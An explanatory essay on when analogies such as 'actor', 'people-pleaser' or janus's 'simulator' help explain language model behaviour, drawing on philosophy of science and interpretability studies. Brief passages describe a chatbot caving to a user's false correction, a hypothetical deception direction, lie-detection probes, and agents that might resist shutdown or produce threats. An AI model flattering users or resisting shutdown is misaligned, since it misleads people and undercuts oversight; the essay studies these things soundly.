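# When Analogies Without a Proven Mechanism Help Explain Language Model Behaviour

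## Analogies, mechanisms and relabelling

A language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Researchers can record every number a model computes, but for most of its behaviour nobody has yet worked out how those numbers lead to the words. So people describe models in terms borrowed from things they understand better, calling them actors, memories, schemers or optimisers.

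Suppose that a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia and gets the right answer, Canberra. The user objects that it is surely Sydney, and the chatbot's next message is an apology followed by "Sydney". One observer explains this by calling the chatbot a people-pleaser, and means by it only that the chatbot gives way when users object. Everyone had just watched it do that. Another observer explains that the model is playing the part of an obliging assistant, much as an actor might. Actors who take a new part take on a new manner, so this observer expects something that nobody has seen yet: if the prompt casts the model as a stern geography teacher, the same objection should leave Canberra standing. That could easily turn out wrong. It is an expectation all the same, and the people-pleaser came with none. (The word itself is not to blame. An observer who added that a people-pleaser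 will also overpraise bad poems would have predicted something too.)

Comparing a language model to an actor is a conceptual analogy, which describes the model in terms borrowed from something better understood. A mechanistic theory explains which parts of a model do what, and how together they produce a behaviour. For the Canberra case, it would have to identify the components that respond to the user's objection and trace how their output makes "Sydney" more likely than "Canberra". Relabelling gives a behaviour a new name without predicting anything beyond what has already been observed. Five tests help to tell a useful analogy from relabelling: whether the analogy rules out some behaviour, whether its users made their prediction before seeing the result, whether it does better than a plainer description, whether it guides a successful intervention, and whether it also applies to new models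 and settings.

### Inside a language model

A language model is an artificial neural network, a long chain of simple mathematical operations on strings of numbers that stand for words. The connections inside the network are described by other numbers, called parameters, and a large model has billions or trillions of them. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, researchers don't know how to choose good parameters in advance, so they start with random ones. They show the model a snippet of text and have it predict the next word. A separate algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely, and the process repeats trillions of times. Engineers choose the text and the objective but not the procedure that the trained network follows, so they have to investigate that procedure afterwards.

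This stage is pre-training. In post-training, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant, and fine-tuning is any further training on a chosen dataset.

As a model processes a prompt, its internal components output numbers called activations. The list of activations at one point in the network, *h*, can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction in that space is given by a vector *d* of length one, and position along it may correspond to a property of the text, such as how polite it is. The product *h*·*d* measures how far the activations lie along the direction. To steer the model, a researcher replaces *h* with *h* + α*d*, where α sets the strength of the change. To ablate the direction, the researcher replaces *h* with *h* − (*h*·*d*)*d*, which removes the part of *h* that lies along *d*. With only two activations, *h* =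 (3, 4) and *d* = (1, 0), steering at α = 2 gives (5, 4) and ablation gives (0, 4). The researcher then lets the model continue and checks how its text has changed.

Experiments of this kind belong to interpretability research, which tries to find out how the inside of a model produces its behaviour. Researchers can also record activations while the model reads one prompt and paste them in while it reads another, a method they have used to locate where a model stores certain facts. The results are often hard to interpret. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers with strong evidence that a concept sits in one part of a model can sometimes alter the model's knowledge of it by changing a different part. Some models contain many separate clusters of components that do exactly the same thing, and sometimes other parts take over when researchers switch one off. So a researcher who disables a component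 and sees no change cannot conclude that the component did nothing. Mechanistic theories are still hard to develop, even with full access to a model's numbers, and people use analogies where such theories are missing.

### Where an analogy's predictions come from

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse divided every analogy into three parts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates by comparing gas molecules to billiard balls. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities, such as both having mass. The negative analogy consists of the known differences, such as billiard balls having colours and molecules not. The neutral analogy consists of properties that nobody yet knows to be shared or not, such as whether molecules have the same cross section as billiard balls when they scatter off one another.

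Only the neutral analogy can yield a new prediction. The known likenesses are already part of the description of the gas, and anyone who uses the analogy has agreed to disregard the known differences. An open point is something true of billiard balls that may or may not be true of molecules, so it can be tested. Hesse wrote, in a passage reproduced in CAUSEweb's *Hesse on Models*, that a main function of an analogy is "to suggest extensions of the theory by considering extensions of the analogy", since we know more about the familiar thing than about the new one. In the actor analogy, the known likeness is that the actor and the model both deliver lines in a character's manner. The known differences include that the actor has a body and goes home after the show. Whether the manner changes with the part is an open point, and the second observer's prediction about Canberra came from it.

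The open points of an analogy may turn out to hold or to fail, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example of each. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds, chemically similar to morphine, as remedies for spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect that researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that the drug might share morphine's narcotic effects, and trials on animals and then people showed that it was an effective painkiller. In the second example, some nineteenth-century physicists thought that atoms gave off light the way tuning forks give off sound, and they spent years searching the lines of the spectrum for the frequency patterns of a harmonic oscillator. Quantum theory later explained the lines differently. The analogy was wrong,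 but it had plenty of predictive content, and physicists made discoveries because the lines did not behave as it had led them to expect. It is worse when an analogy becomes so entrenched that researchers gather only the data that fit it.

In *Analogy and Confirmation Theory*, Hesse used probability to examine how much evidence an analogy supplies before anyone tests it. Suppose that object *a* has two properties and that object *b* is known to share one of them. In the inductive logic of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, the probability that *b* also has the other is (λ/4 + 1)/(λ/2 + 1), where λ is a constant that governs how quickly one learns from experience. At λ = 2 this is 0.75, up from one half at the start. But if there is also a single known difference between *a* and *b*, the probability falls back to exactly one half. Real analogues always differ somewhere, so under this rule nobody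 could learn anything from an analogy. Hesse showed that a revised system of Carnap's avoids this result. In that system, evidence about platinum counts for more than evidence about oxygen when judging whether rhodium, a metal very similar to platinum, has some property.

Paul Bartha, a later philosopher, denies that analogies confirm anything in this sense. He argues that we already know of the likeness when we set out the argument, so pointing to it cannot raise the probability of the conclusion. It can only show that the conclusion is plausible enough to take seriously. This disagreement matters little for language models, because anyone with access to a chatbot can put the geography teacher in the prompt and observe the result. An archaeologist cannot question the makers of an ancient pot and may have only analogy to go on.

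### The dormitive virtue

The stock example of an empty explanation comes from Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673). Examiners ask a would-be doctor why opium makes people sleep, and the candidate replies that it has a "dormitive virtue", whose nature is to make the senses drowsy. The doctors applaud and admit the candidate to the profession. Taylor's *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle* gives the general pattern, in which a thing reliably does something because it has the virtue of doing it, and collects complaints about it from writers of the time. Joseph Glanvill called the claim that fire burns in virtue of its heat "an empty dry return to the Question". John Locke remarked that crediting digestion to a faculty is saying that something able to digest does the digesting. Nicolas Malebranche complained that philosophers gave fire as many faculties as it has effects, such as one for drying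 things, another for hardening them and another for softening them.

Taylor finds a dilemma behind these complaints. The virtue may be just the fact that opium puts people to sleep, which makes the explanation circular, or it may be a separate thing that causes the sleep, in which case nobody knows what it is. Either way, the answer lacks the detail a modern doctor could give, which is that opium contains alkaloids such as morphine that bind to receptors in the brain.

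The philosopher David Lewis nevertheless found some information in the candidate's answer. In *Causal Explanation*, he argued that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history, even if only a little. Suppose opium merchants know that their product is inert, so they watch their customers and secretly give a real sleeping drug to anyone who takes opium. The candidate's answer rules this out. If it is correct, the effect depends on some properties of the opium itself, so it should recur with the next patient even when no merchant is present. Taylor adds that the phrase at least directs the search for a cause to the opium rather than to the sleepers or their surroundings.

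This defence is fair, but it leaves the explanation with very little content. Anyone who had noticed that opium has put people to sleep before would expect the same of the next dose. Saying that a chatbot invents book titles because it has a "tendency to hallucinate" is about as informative. The phrase places the cause in the model rather than in one user's odd wording, so other users should get invented titles too. But we can't infer from it which subjects will produce them, how often, or what would stop them.

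An analogy can do better on Lewis's account, because explanatory information may be abstract. Someone might explain an event by saying that the process behind it is a case of underdamped feedback, without knowing what acts as the damper, or by saying that the process resembles a familiar one. Philosophers dispute whether such a claim amounts to an explanation when the mechanism is missing, but the claim can be wrong, since the process may not be of that kind.

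### Names that summarise and names that posit

A psychologist who speaks of "drive" or "habit" may only be summing up what an animal does, or may be claiming that something inside the animal makes it do so. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948), in *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables*, proposed different terms for the two uses. An intervening variable summarises observations. Their example from physics is electrical resistance, since stating the resistance of a wire means stating how much current a given voltage will produce. A hypothetical construct also refers to a supposed entity or process that nobody has observed, such as the electron. Correct readings of volts and amperes are enough to make the statement about resistance true, but a theory about electrons could still be false even if all the readings were correct. MacCorquodale and Meehl, following the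 philosopher Hans Reichenbach, call what the theory claims beyond the observations its "surplus meaning".

A physicist can derive the law that a gas's pressure times its volume is constant at a given temperature by assuming that the gas consists of small particles that obey the laws of mechanics, and adding some assumptions about their size and elasticity, but can't derive the particles from the law.

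Their main case was "habit strength", a quantity in the learning theory of the psychologist Clark Hull. Hull defined it by an equation:

habit strength = *M*(1 − e^(−*kw*)) · e^(−*jt*) · e^(−*ut′*) · (1 − e^(−*iN*))

Here *w* is the amount of reward, *t* its delay, *t′* the time between stimulus and response, and *N* the number of rewarded trials. The other letters are constants. MacCorquodale and Meehl pointed out that one could group the four factors in fifteen equivalent ways and name each group. If habit strength is only a name for one of these groups, asking whether it exists just means asking whether the equation fits the rats' behaviour. If Hull also meant a state of the rat's nervous system, the theory could be wrong even if the equation fit perfectly.

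A term that only summarises behaviour can still be useful. Physicists can measure an electric current by the silver it deposits, by the deflection of a needle or by the hydrogen it separates out of water. These measures agree, which is a fact about the world that no definition could guarantee. A summary term that ties several measures together can therefore be used to make predictions without positing anything hidden. If "people-pleaser" covers both giving way to objections and overpraising bad poems, then anyone who uses the term is claiming that chatbots that do more of one also do more of the other, which may be false.

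MacCorquodale and Meehl worried most about terms that shift from one use to the other without notice. Psychoanalysts would introduce "libido" as a general name for sexual needs or basic strivings. Some pages later they would describe it as flowing, meeting a dam, returning to earlier channels and turning into anxiety, and would use these hydraulic properties as explanations. The nervous system contains no pipes, so MacCorquodale and Meehl asked that a hypothetical construct be compatible with what is known at the next level down, though they allowed that its formal pattern might match some undiscovered property of nervous tissue. For a language model, the next level down is its parameters and activations, which researchers can inspect far more freely than anyone could inspect a brain in 1948.

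Programmers face a similar temptation when they name the parts of their programs. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott attacked "wishful mnemonics", which Ireson-Paine summarises as names for what you would like the program to do rather than what it does. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes the central passage, in which McDermott wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". He said the researcher should instead call the loop "G0034" and see whether anyone comes to believe that it implements some part of understanding.

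Mitchell extends the complaint to tests. Programs outscored people on benchmarks with names like the "General Language Understanding Evaluation", which led to headlines that computers now read better than humans. But the tests covered only a narrow version of the skill, and programs could often pass them using statistical shortcuts. Mitchell argues that such wording, even if experts know it is shorthand, misleads the public and can unconsciously shape how experts think about their own systems. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call for the same care with present-day chatbots. They accept "as-if" talk of goals or memory where a system's performance supports it, but treat whether the system has real understanding or intention as a further question, to be asked separately for each capacity.

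McDermott's remedy also works for interpretability research. Suppose researchers find a direction in a model's activations and name it the deception direction. Renaming it G0034 makes it clearer that they may have shown only that steering along it makes the model write more false sentences, and that the intent to mislead came from the name. But a label like "G0034" doesn't suggest new hypotheses, because Hesse's open points come from the borrowed word and what we know about the thing it usually describes. It seems sensible to use the suggestive name for thinking up experiments and the blank one for reporting the results.

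### Genes and instincts

At first, the word "gene" carried almost as little information as G0034. The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced it in 1909 for whatever influences an organism's hereditary traits. According to Portin, Johannsen wanted the term free of any hypothesis about its physical or chemical nature, so that biologists would treat genes as units for calculation. More than a decade later, a prominent biologist reported that some people still regarded genes as "a convenient fiction or algebraic symbolism", according to the Center for Genetics and Society.

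The calculations were strict, though. Under rules that go back to Gregor Mendel, each egg or pollen cell carries one unit of each gene. If two pea plants each have one unit for purple flowers and one for white, and only plants with two white units flower white, then a quarter of their offspring should have white flowers, because half of each parent's reproductive cells carry the white unit and ½ × ½ = ¼. Breeders could check this by counting. Under Mendel's rules, different genes also sort independently of one another. Where the counts departed from this, geneticists learned that genes close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, and the size of the departure helped them work out the order of the genes. On the classical view, which Portin dates to the 1910s through the 1930s, the gene was the smallest unit of transmission, recombination, mutation and function. These could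 have turned out to be different units, just as the silver and the needle could have disagreed. Biologists later found that genes have a definite size and lie in a line along the chromosomes, and by then the word "gene" had guided decades of experiments.

Psychologists of the same period also had a word without a mechanism, "instinct", but did much less with it. William McDougall and others listed human instincts, including pugnacity to explain fighting, gregariousness to explain seeking company and acquisitiveness to explain collecting things. McDougall paired the principal instincts with emotions, such as pugnacity with anger, which gave critics something to check. But the lists grew, and psychologists could add an instinct for any conduct not already covered, just as Malebranche's philosophers had added faculties to fire. People fought because of their pugnacity, and the evidence for the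 pugnacity was that they fought. If they ran away instead, an instinct of flight explained that. By contrast, a breeder who counted white flowers on half the plants, where the rules allowed a quarter, had to give up at least one assumption.

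## How to tell whether a vocabulary predicts anything

A vocabulary for language models may predict behaviour, as Mendel's rules predicted inheritance, or only name it, as the lists of instincts did. The five tests show the difference, though a vocabulary can pass some of them and fail others.

### Does it forbid something?

The philosopher Karl Popper wanted to know what distinguished Einstein's theory of relativity from Freudian psychoanalysis and Marx's theory of history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), Popper objected that followers of Freud and Marx could explain any event, because they could always adjust the explanation afterwards. Relativity was riskier because Einstein's equations predicted that the sun bends passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, and the astronomers who photographed an eclipse in 1919 could have measured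 a different angle.

The actor analogy passes this test if its users predict something the model won't do, such as abandon the answer that Canberra is Australia's capital while it plays a stern geography teacher. It fails if they wait until the teacher gives way and then say the model must have been playing a teacher who lacked confidence. Popper called such a rescue ad hoc when it explains a single difficulty and can't be tested independently. For example, chemists once held that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. When some things turned out to gain weight as they burned, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. A rescue is more respectable if it has testable consequences of its own. If the teacher's lack of confidence was the problem, a prompt with a confident teacher should do better, which takes a minute to check.

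Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a vocabulary will rarely rule out an answer completely. It can still imply, for example, that the teacher gives way in at most 5% of conversations. If the teacher then gave way in 40 out of 100, that result would be hard to reconcile with the prediction.

### Did the prediction come first?

A hypothesis accommodates data if someone designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without having been designed to. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, defines the terms this way because a theory can predict data that were already known. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit well before Einstein published general relativity, but he seems not to have used it in building the theory, so the theory predicted it.

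Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether predicting a result supports a theory more than explaining one already known. William Whewell thought that a theory couldn't correctly predict a surprising result by luck. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and should not impress scientists. John Maynard Keynes agreed with Mill, and thought the opposite view was tempting because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it. That reason strengthens the hypothesis, but a lucky guess gains no support from being made early.

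A thought experiment by Patrick Maher supports the opposite view. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results, and adds that the next flip will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results before the first flip, also ending with heads, and gets the first 99 right. Both now have the same theory and the same evidence for it, yet almost anyone would trust the second person more about the last flip. Maher explains that the second person probably has a reliable method, since a guesser would get 99 flips right only about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts, while the first person's recital is no evidence of a method. Marc Lange pointed out that if the 99 flips had strictly alternated between tails and heads, we would trust both people about equally. So predicting the results in advance seems to matter most when they look random and we can't see for ourselves whether they follow a pattern.

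Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that the danger of accommodation is overfitting. Data contain random error, and a theory adjusted to fit every point will fit the error as well as the pattern. A successful prediction is a sign that this hasn't happened. But if we can directly measure how complicated each theory is and how well it fits, they think it no longer matters whether a theory predicted the data or accommodated them. Most philosophers now hold some form of what Dellsén calls weak predictivism, the view that prediction matters only as a sign of some other virtue. Dellsén adds that accommodation has an advantage too, because scientists who already have a hypothesis may be tempted to doctor the data to suit it, while data that came before the hypothesis are less open to that suspicion.

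Deborah Mayo asks how likely a hypothesis would be to pass its test if it were false. By this standard, building a hypothesis from the data may be harmless. When a teacher averages a class's exam scores, the resulting claim about the average is bound to fit the scores, but it could hardly fit them if it were false. Mayo contrasts this with a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. The study found several strong correlations, but it probably would have found several by chance.

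People who look for patterns in language models often search thousands of transcripts or internal components, so they can find patterns that are there by chance. Nobody can count the adjustable parts of a vocabulary such as "it's playing a character", so we can't measure how easily it could be made to fit any result. It is therefore worth recording whether the prediction came before the result. A vocabulary passes if its users write down which prompts will draw the behaviour before running them. It fails if they read the transcripts, notice a pattern and name it after a human trait without testing it further. Running new prompts costs almost nothing, so this is easy to fix.

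### Does it beat a plain baseline?

Alan Musgrave proposed that a prediction should count as novel only if the best rival theory doesn't also make it. For language models the rival may be very simple, and we can compare the two numerically. If a description gives probability *p* to what then happens, that outcome adds log₂(1/*p*) bits to its total. An outcome given a 50% chance adds 1 bit and one given a 20% chance adds 2.32, so better forecasts have lower totals.

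Suppose that researchers try 100 new prompts on a model and 20 of them draw bad behaviour. A baseline that gave every prompt a 20% chance costs

20 × log₂(1/0.2) + 80 × log₂(1/0.8) = 46.4 + 25.8 = 72.2 bits.

Someone who thinks of the model as an actor has sorted the same prompts beforehand. Thirty of them cast the model as a villain, and past experience suggests that such prompts draw bad behaviour half the time. The other 70 get a rate of 7.1%. When the results come in, 15 of the 30 and 5 of the 70 have gone badly. The first group costs 30 bits, at one bit each, and the second costs

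5 × log₂(1/0.071) + 65 × log₂(1/0.929) = 26.0 bits.

The total is 56.0 bits, about 16 fewer than the baseline, which means the actor forecast gave the actual results about 75,000 times the probability that the baseline did. The forecast could also have done much worse than the baseline. If casting made no difference, we would expect about 6 bad results among the 30 prompts and 14 among the 70, and the total would have been 89.3 bits.

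The two rates have to come from separate data. Anyone who chooses them after seeing the results can divide the prompts into 100 groups of one, give each group a rate of 0% or 100%, and reduce the bits needed to record the results to zero without predicting anything. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out a correction for milder cases. It takes the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of a model gives to the data and subtracts *k*, the number of adjustable quantities. Each adjustable quantity lowers the result by about 1.44 bits, so if our researcher had fitted two rates to the 100 results and the baseline's defender had fitted one, the saving would shrink from 16.2 bits to 14.8. The correction doesn't account for choosing which prompts go into which group after seeing the results.

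A label assigned only after seeing the behaviour does not shorten the description of the results. Suppose an observer waits for the results and then says that the model was "in a dark mood" on the 20 bad prompts. Once we know the moods, we need no more bits to record the outcomes, but we still have to record the moods. Identifying 20 prompts out of 100 takes about 69 bits, and stating that there were 20, when there could have been any number from 0 to 100, takes about 7 more. The total of 76 bits is slightly more than the baseline.

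A flat 20% is a weak baseline, though. A fairer one predicts that the model will act as its training examples did on similar prompts. The villain prompts may also be the ones that most resemble harmful text in the training data. If so, sorting prompts by that resemblance would give nearly the same two groups, and the word "actor" would save few bits or none.

Claims about the inside of a model need a different baseline, namely what the same method finds in a copy with random parameters. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions shown. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for a version of BERT, an early language model, that had random parameters. When it processed 300 sentences from film reviews,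 a simple classifier could still use its activations to tell favourable sentences from unfavourable ones with some success. Finding "sentiment" inside a trained model therefore means little until the result clearly exceeds this baseline.

### Does it guide a successful intervention?

A description may match a model's behaviour by coincidence. A good way to check is to use the vocabulary to choose a change to a prompt, some training data or a direction in the activations, then see whether the behaviour shifts as the vocabulary implies. The vocabulary fails this test if an arbitrary change of the same size works just as well.

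Even that comparison may not be enough. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B ten questions that each offered two possible capitals, and looked for neurons (single activations inside the model) that mattered to the answer. Setting 12 chosen neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random ones hardly changed it. On ten new questions, zeroing the chosen neurons still cut the preference by 24%. "Capital-city neurons" would be a natural name for them.

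Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with those the same neurons had taken on other capital questions, and the preference did not change. The values were nearly the same for every country, so there was no sign that the neurons contained anything specific to Paris. Zeroing them had removed a constant that the answer depended on. This result is consistent with "the model needs these neurons" but not with "these neurons know the capitals", although both claims would have passed the comparison with random neurons.

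In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal relevance from causal role. A part is causally relevant if disturbing it disrupts the behaviour. Its role is what it contributes to the behaviour, which the disturbance may not reveal. For example, when neuroscientists briefly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing suffers at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The sudden silencing impaired the song by disrupting circuits downstream. Hu and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state what operation they think a part performs, and to predict from it which quantities an intervention should change and which should stay much the same.

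### Does it carry over?

A vocabulary that works on one model with one set of prompts may describe only those prompts. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) gives an example from research on lie detection. Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on affirmative statements to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true. The classifier failed when Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on sentences containing negations, so it had not learned to detect truth in general. Later researchers reported that larger models have a direction for truth that works across datasets. Bürger and colleagues found that two directions describe the activations better, one for truth in general and another that also depends on whether the sentence contains a negation.

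Friedman and Duede list four things that researchers can vary to test how widely a description applies: the model's training and standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools the model can use, and the conversation so far. The actor analogy would pass such a test if its users correctly predicted how another company's model behaves when cast as a villain, without adjusting the analogy further. If a vocabulary fails in some cases, a narrower claim may still hold, but its users then have to say where that claim stops applying. If they can work that out only by trying each new case, they are no longer using the vocabulary to predict.

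### Must an explanation describe a mechanism?

A vocabulary could pass all five tests even if nobody knows how the model produces the behaviour. Philosophers disagree about whether such a vocabulary would explain anything.

Those who say no are often called mechanists, and Carl Craver is among the best known. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that knowing the parts and what they do helps people change the result, which is a large part of the appeal of their view. Craver grades accounts on two scales, which *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* (2020) sets out. One measures how well supported an account is, from how a thing possibly works, to how it plausibly works, to how it actually works. The other measures completeness, from a sketch to a full model.

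Craver's favourite example is a set of equations by Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley for the electrical pulse in a nerve cell. The equations fit the pulse very well, but Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that the equations did not explain it. According to Craver, the explanation came only as later researchers discovered the underlying mechanism. By this standard, "the model is playing a character" is at best a sketch, because the word "playing" stands in for a missing mechanism.

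An account of how something could work may still change people's minds. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) cites Thomas Schelling's model of segregated cities. Schelling placed two kinds of counter on a grid and moved a counter whenever fewer than, say, a third of its neighbours were of its own kind. The counters ended up in separate districts. This didn't show why any actual city is segregated, but people could no longer safely assume that segregation must come from strong prejudice or systematic discrimination. Similarly, if someone showed that a system trained only to imitate text can produce threats in a story about a threatened machine, we would learn that threats don't require a wish to survive, but not what produced a threat in any particular model.

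Daniel Dennett set a lower standard for descriptions. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) argues that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more compact than listing them element by element. The website Geometry Matters illustrates this with Tyler Millhouse's six images of a checkerboard, each noisier than the last. Each takes up 65 kilobytes uncompressed. A compression program reduces the clean board to 1 kilobyte and the next four to 19, 30, 46 and 58, but can't shrink the noisiest at all. The pattern fades gradually, and how much of it remains doesn't depend on whether anyone has noticed it. Dennett thought of beliefs as patterns of this kind. We predict a great deal about other people from a few guesses about what they believe and want, without looking inside their heads. The actor vocabulary's 16 bits are a small pattern of the same kind.

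The usual objection is that a compact, accurate description can still be wrong about how something works. Ptolemaic astronomers predicted the positions of the planets well by adding circles to circles, although planets don't move that way. Suzuki and Sugawara report that some linguists raise the same objection to treating language models as theories of human language. *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* takes a position between Craver's and Dennett's, arguing that some psychological models of how people recognise and categorise objects meet the standards for explanation even though they don't describe mechanisms.

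Dennett and Craver could agree on how a vocabulary scored on every test and still disagree about whether to call it an explanation. Their disagreement matters in practice when conditions are unfamiliar. Someone who knows the mechanism then has a better chance of predicting when the pattern will break than someone who knows only the pattern and must keep checking whether it holds.

Friedman and Duede examine the vocabulary of belief, desire and intention. Researchers who look for beliefs in a model often start with a list of what beliefs do: they tend to be true, fit together, turn up across many subjects and guide behaviour. If an internal state does all this, the researchers conclude that it is a belief. Friedman and Duede object that a different state could meet the same criteria. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent, and act on it throughout a trial, without believing it. Philosophers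 distinguish acceptance from belief by varying the circumstances, since acceptance changes with what is at stake, while belief should change only with the evidence. A classifier trained on activations is too coarse to show the difference. Friedman and Duede note that studying a part in isolation may not reveal its function, just as nobody would arrive at the idea of flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own. They want severe tests of behaviour, in Mayo's sense, across many kinds of conversation.

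Geng and colleagues asked models for an opinion, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and had them choose between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models had debated the subject or read about it, both their stated opinions and their choices had shifted. Friedman and Duede use this example to point out that the result can be reported without mentioning genuine beliefs. Reported that way, it is a useful warning about long conversations, but the word "belief" is then a summary, in MacCorquodale and Meehl's sense, of what the models said and chose.

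They concede that work on mechanisms deserves to continue, and Williams and colleagues accept in turn that such work needs behavioural evidence. Different procedures can produce the same answers, so behaviour alone can't show which one a network uses. But odd errors and breakdowns in unusual cases narrow the choice, and finding out what an internal part contributes requires observing what the whole system does.

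An analogy may be useful without explaining anything. Mechanists often treat highly idealised models as aids to thinking or steps towards a better account, and "actor" and "memory" could serve the same purposes. An analogy used this way needs to pass only the first test to be useful, because a clear failure is also informative, as it was with the tuning forks. But its users shouldn't count the experiments it inspired as evidence that it is true.

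### Many mechanisms for one network

Mechanists also have a problem. If an explanation must describe the actual mechanism, the usual checks should identify just one, but on small networks they don't.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can reach the same answers through different intermediate steps. It might work out "A or B" and "both A and B" and then combine them, or it might work out "A without B" and "B without A" and combine those. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so the researchers could search it exhaustively.

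They first tried every possible way of cutting the network down and found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that still computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for every consistent way of reading the units in each circuit as logical steps, and found 535.8 per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in all. Next they took two candidate procedures and searched the network for groups of units that matched the steps of each, meaning that changing a step had the same effect on the answer as changing the matching units. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure.

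Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline stopped at about four functions. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

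Some of this abundance comes from lenient checks. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, researchers can match any procedure perfectly to any network if they may use an arbitrarily complicated mapping. In experiments, such mappings scored almost perfectly even on networks with random parameters. They resemble the forecast with 100 groups of one prompt, except that they also worked on fresh inputs, so the usual check for overfitting would not have detected the problem. Allowing only simple mappings helps, but the result then depends on assuming that the network stores information simply.

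Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why. Evidence from language models is mixed. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, all for the task of continuing a repeated sequence. Circuits found with common words had different connections from those found with rare words, but each kind also worked on the other's words. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the performance. So many different circuits may carry out the same computation, which is a milder problem than having many rival procedures. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its alternative circuits were not interchangeable in function.

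Yavuz found another kind of surplus in questions that take two steps. One goes from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. When Yavuz copied in the values of 12 neurons from a question about the film's main character, a model answered "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12, and in one model four neurons were enough. Across three models, the full group changed the preferred answer on 28 questions. On 17 of these, at least two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone.

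Validation is therefore a matter of degree, because each control rules out only some rival explanations. Testing random neurons rules out the possibility that any disturbance would have the same effect. Using values from other questions rules out the possibility that a constant would work as well, and testing new models rules out a quirk of one network. More than one mechanism may still fit the results. Yavuz's experiments support the claim that certain small groups of neurons can change the answer from "Scar" to "Simba", but they don't show that any one of those groups is the model's only route to the answer.

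## Language models as simulators of characters

In 2022 a pseudonymous writer, janus, published an online essay called "Simulators" about models like OpenAI's GPT-3, which had been through pre-training but little or no post-training. Writers on the risks of AI had long sorted imagined machines into agents, which act to reach a goal, oracles, which give true answers, and genies, which carry out commands. Janus thought GPT-3 was none of these, although it could imitate all of them. It could plan a smuggler's route past border guards or the guards' patrols, depending on the prompt, so neither goal could be the model's own. It wasn't an oracle either, since pre-training rewards text that resembles the training data, and much of that data came from people who were wrong.

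Janus compared the model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern every movement of a student's pen during an exam, but if the student fails, the grade reflects the student's knowledge, and another student under the same laws may pass. Janus called the model a simulator and the people and situations in its text simulacra. On this view, goals, knowledge and honesty belong to the simulacra rather than to the simulator.

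Comparing a language model to a simulator had consequences that people could check. An agent that wanted to predict text well might write text that is easy to continue, or resist being switched off, since it can't predict anything afterwards. Janus expected neither from GPT-3, because in pre-training a model only predicts text that already exists, and nothing rewards it for the effects of its own output. The comparison also implies that no single prompt can measure what a model can do, just as one student's exam can't measure what physics allows. One user had already got a correct answer from GPT-3 by telling it to simulate a much cleverer version of itself.

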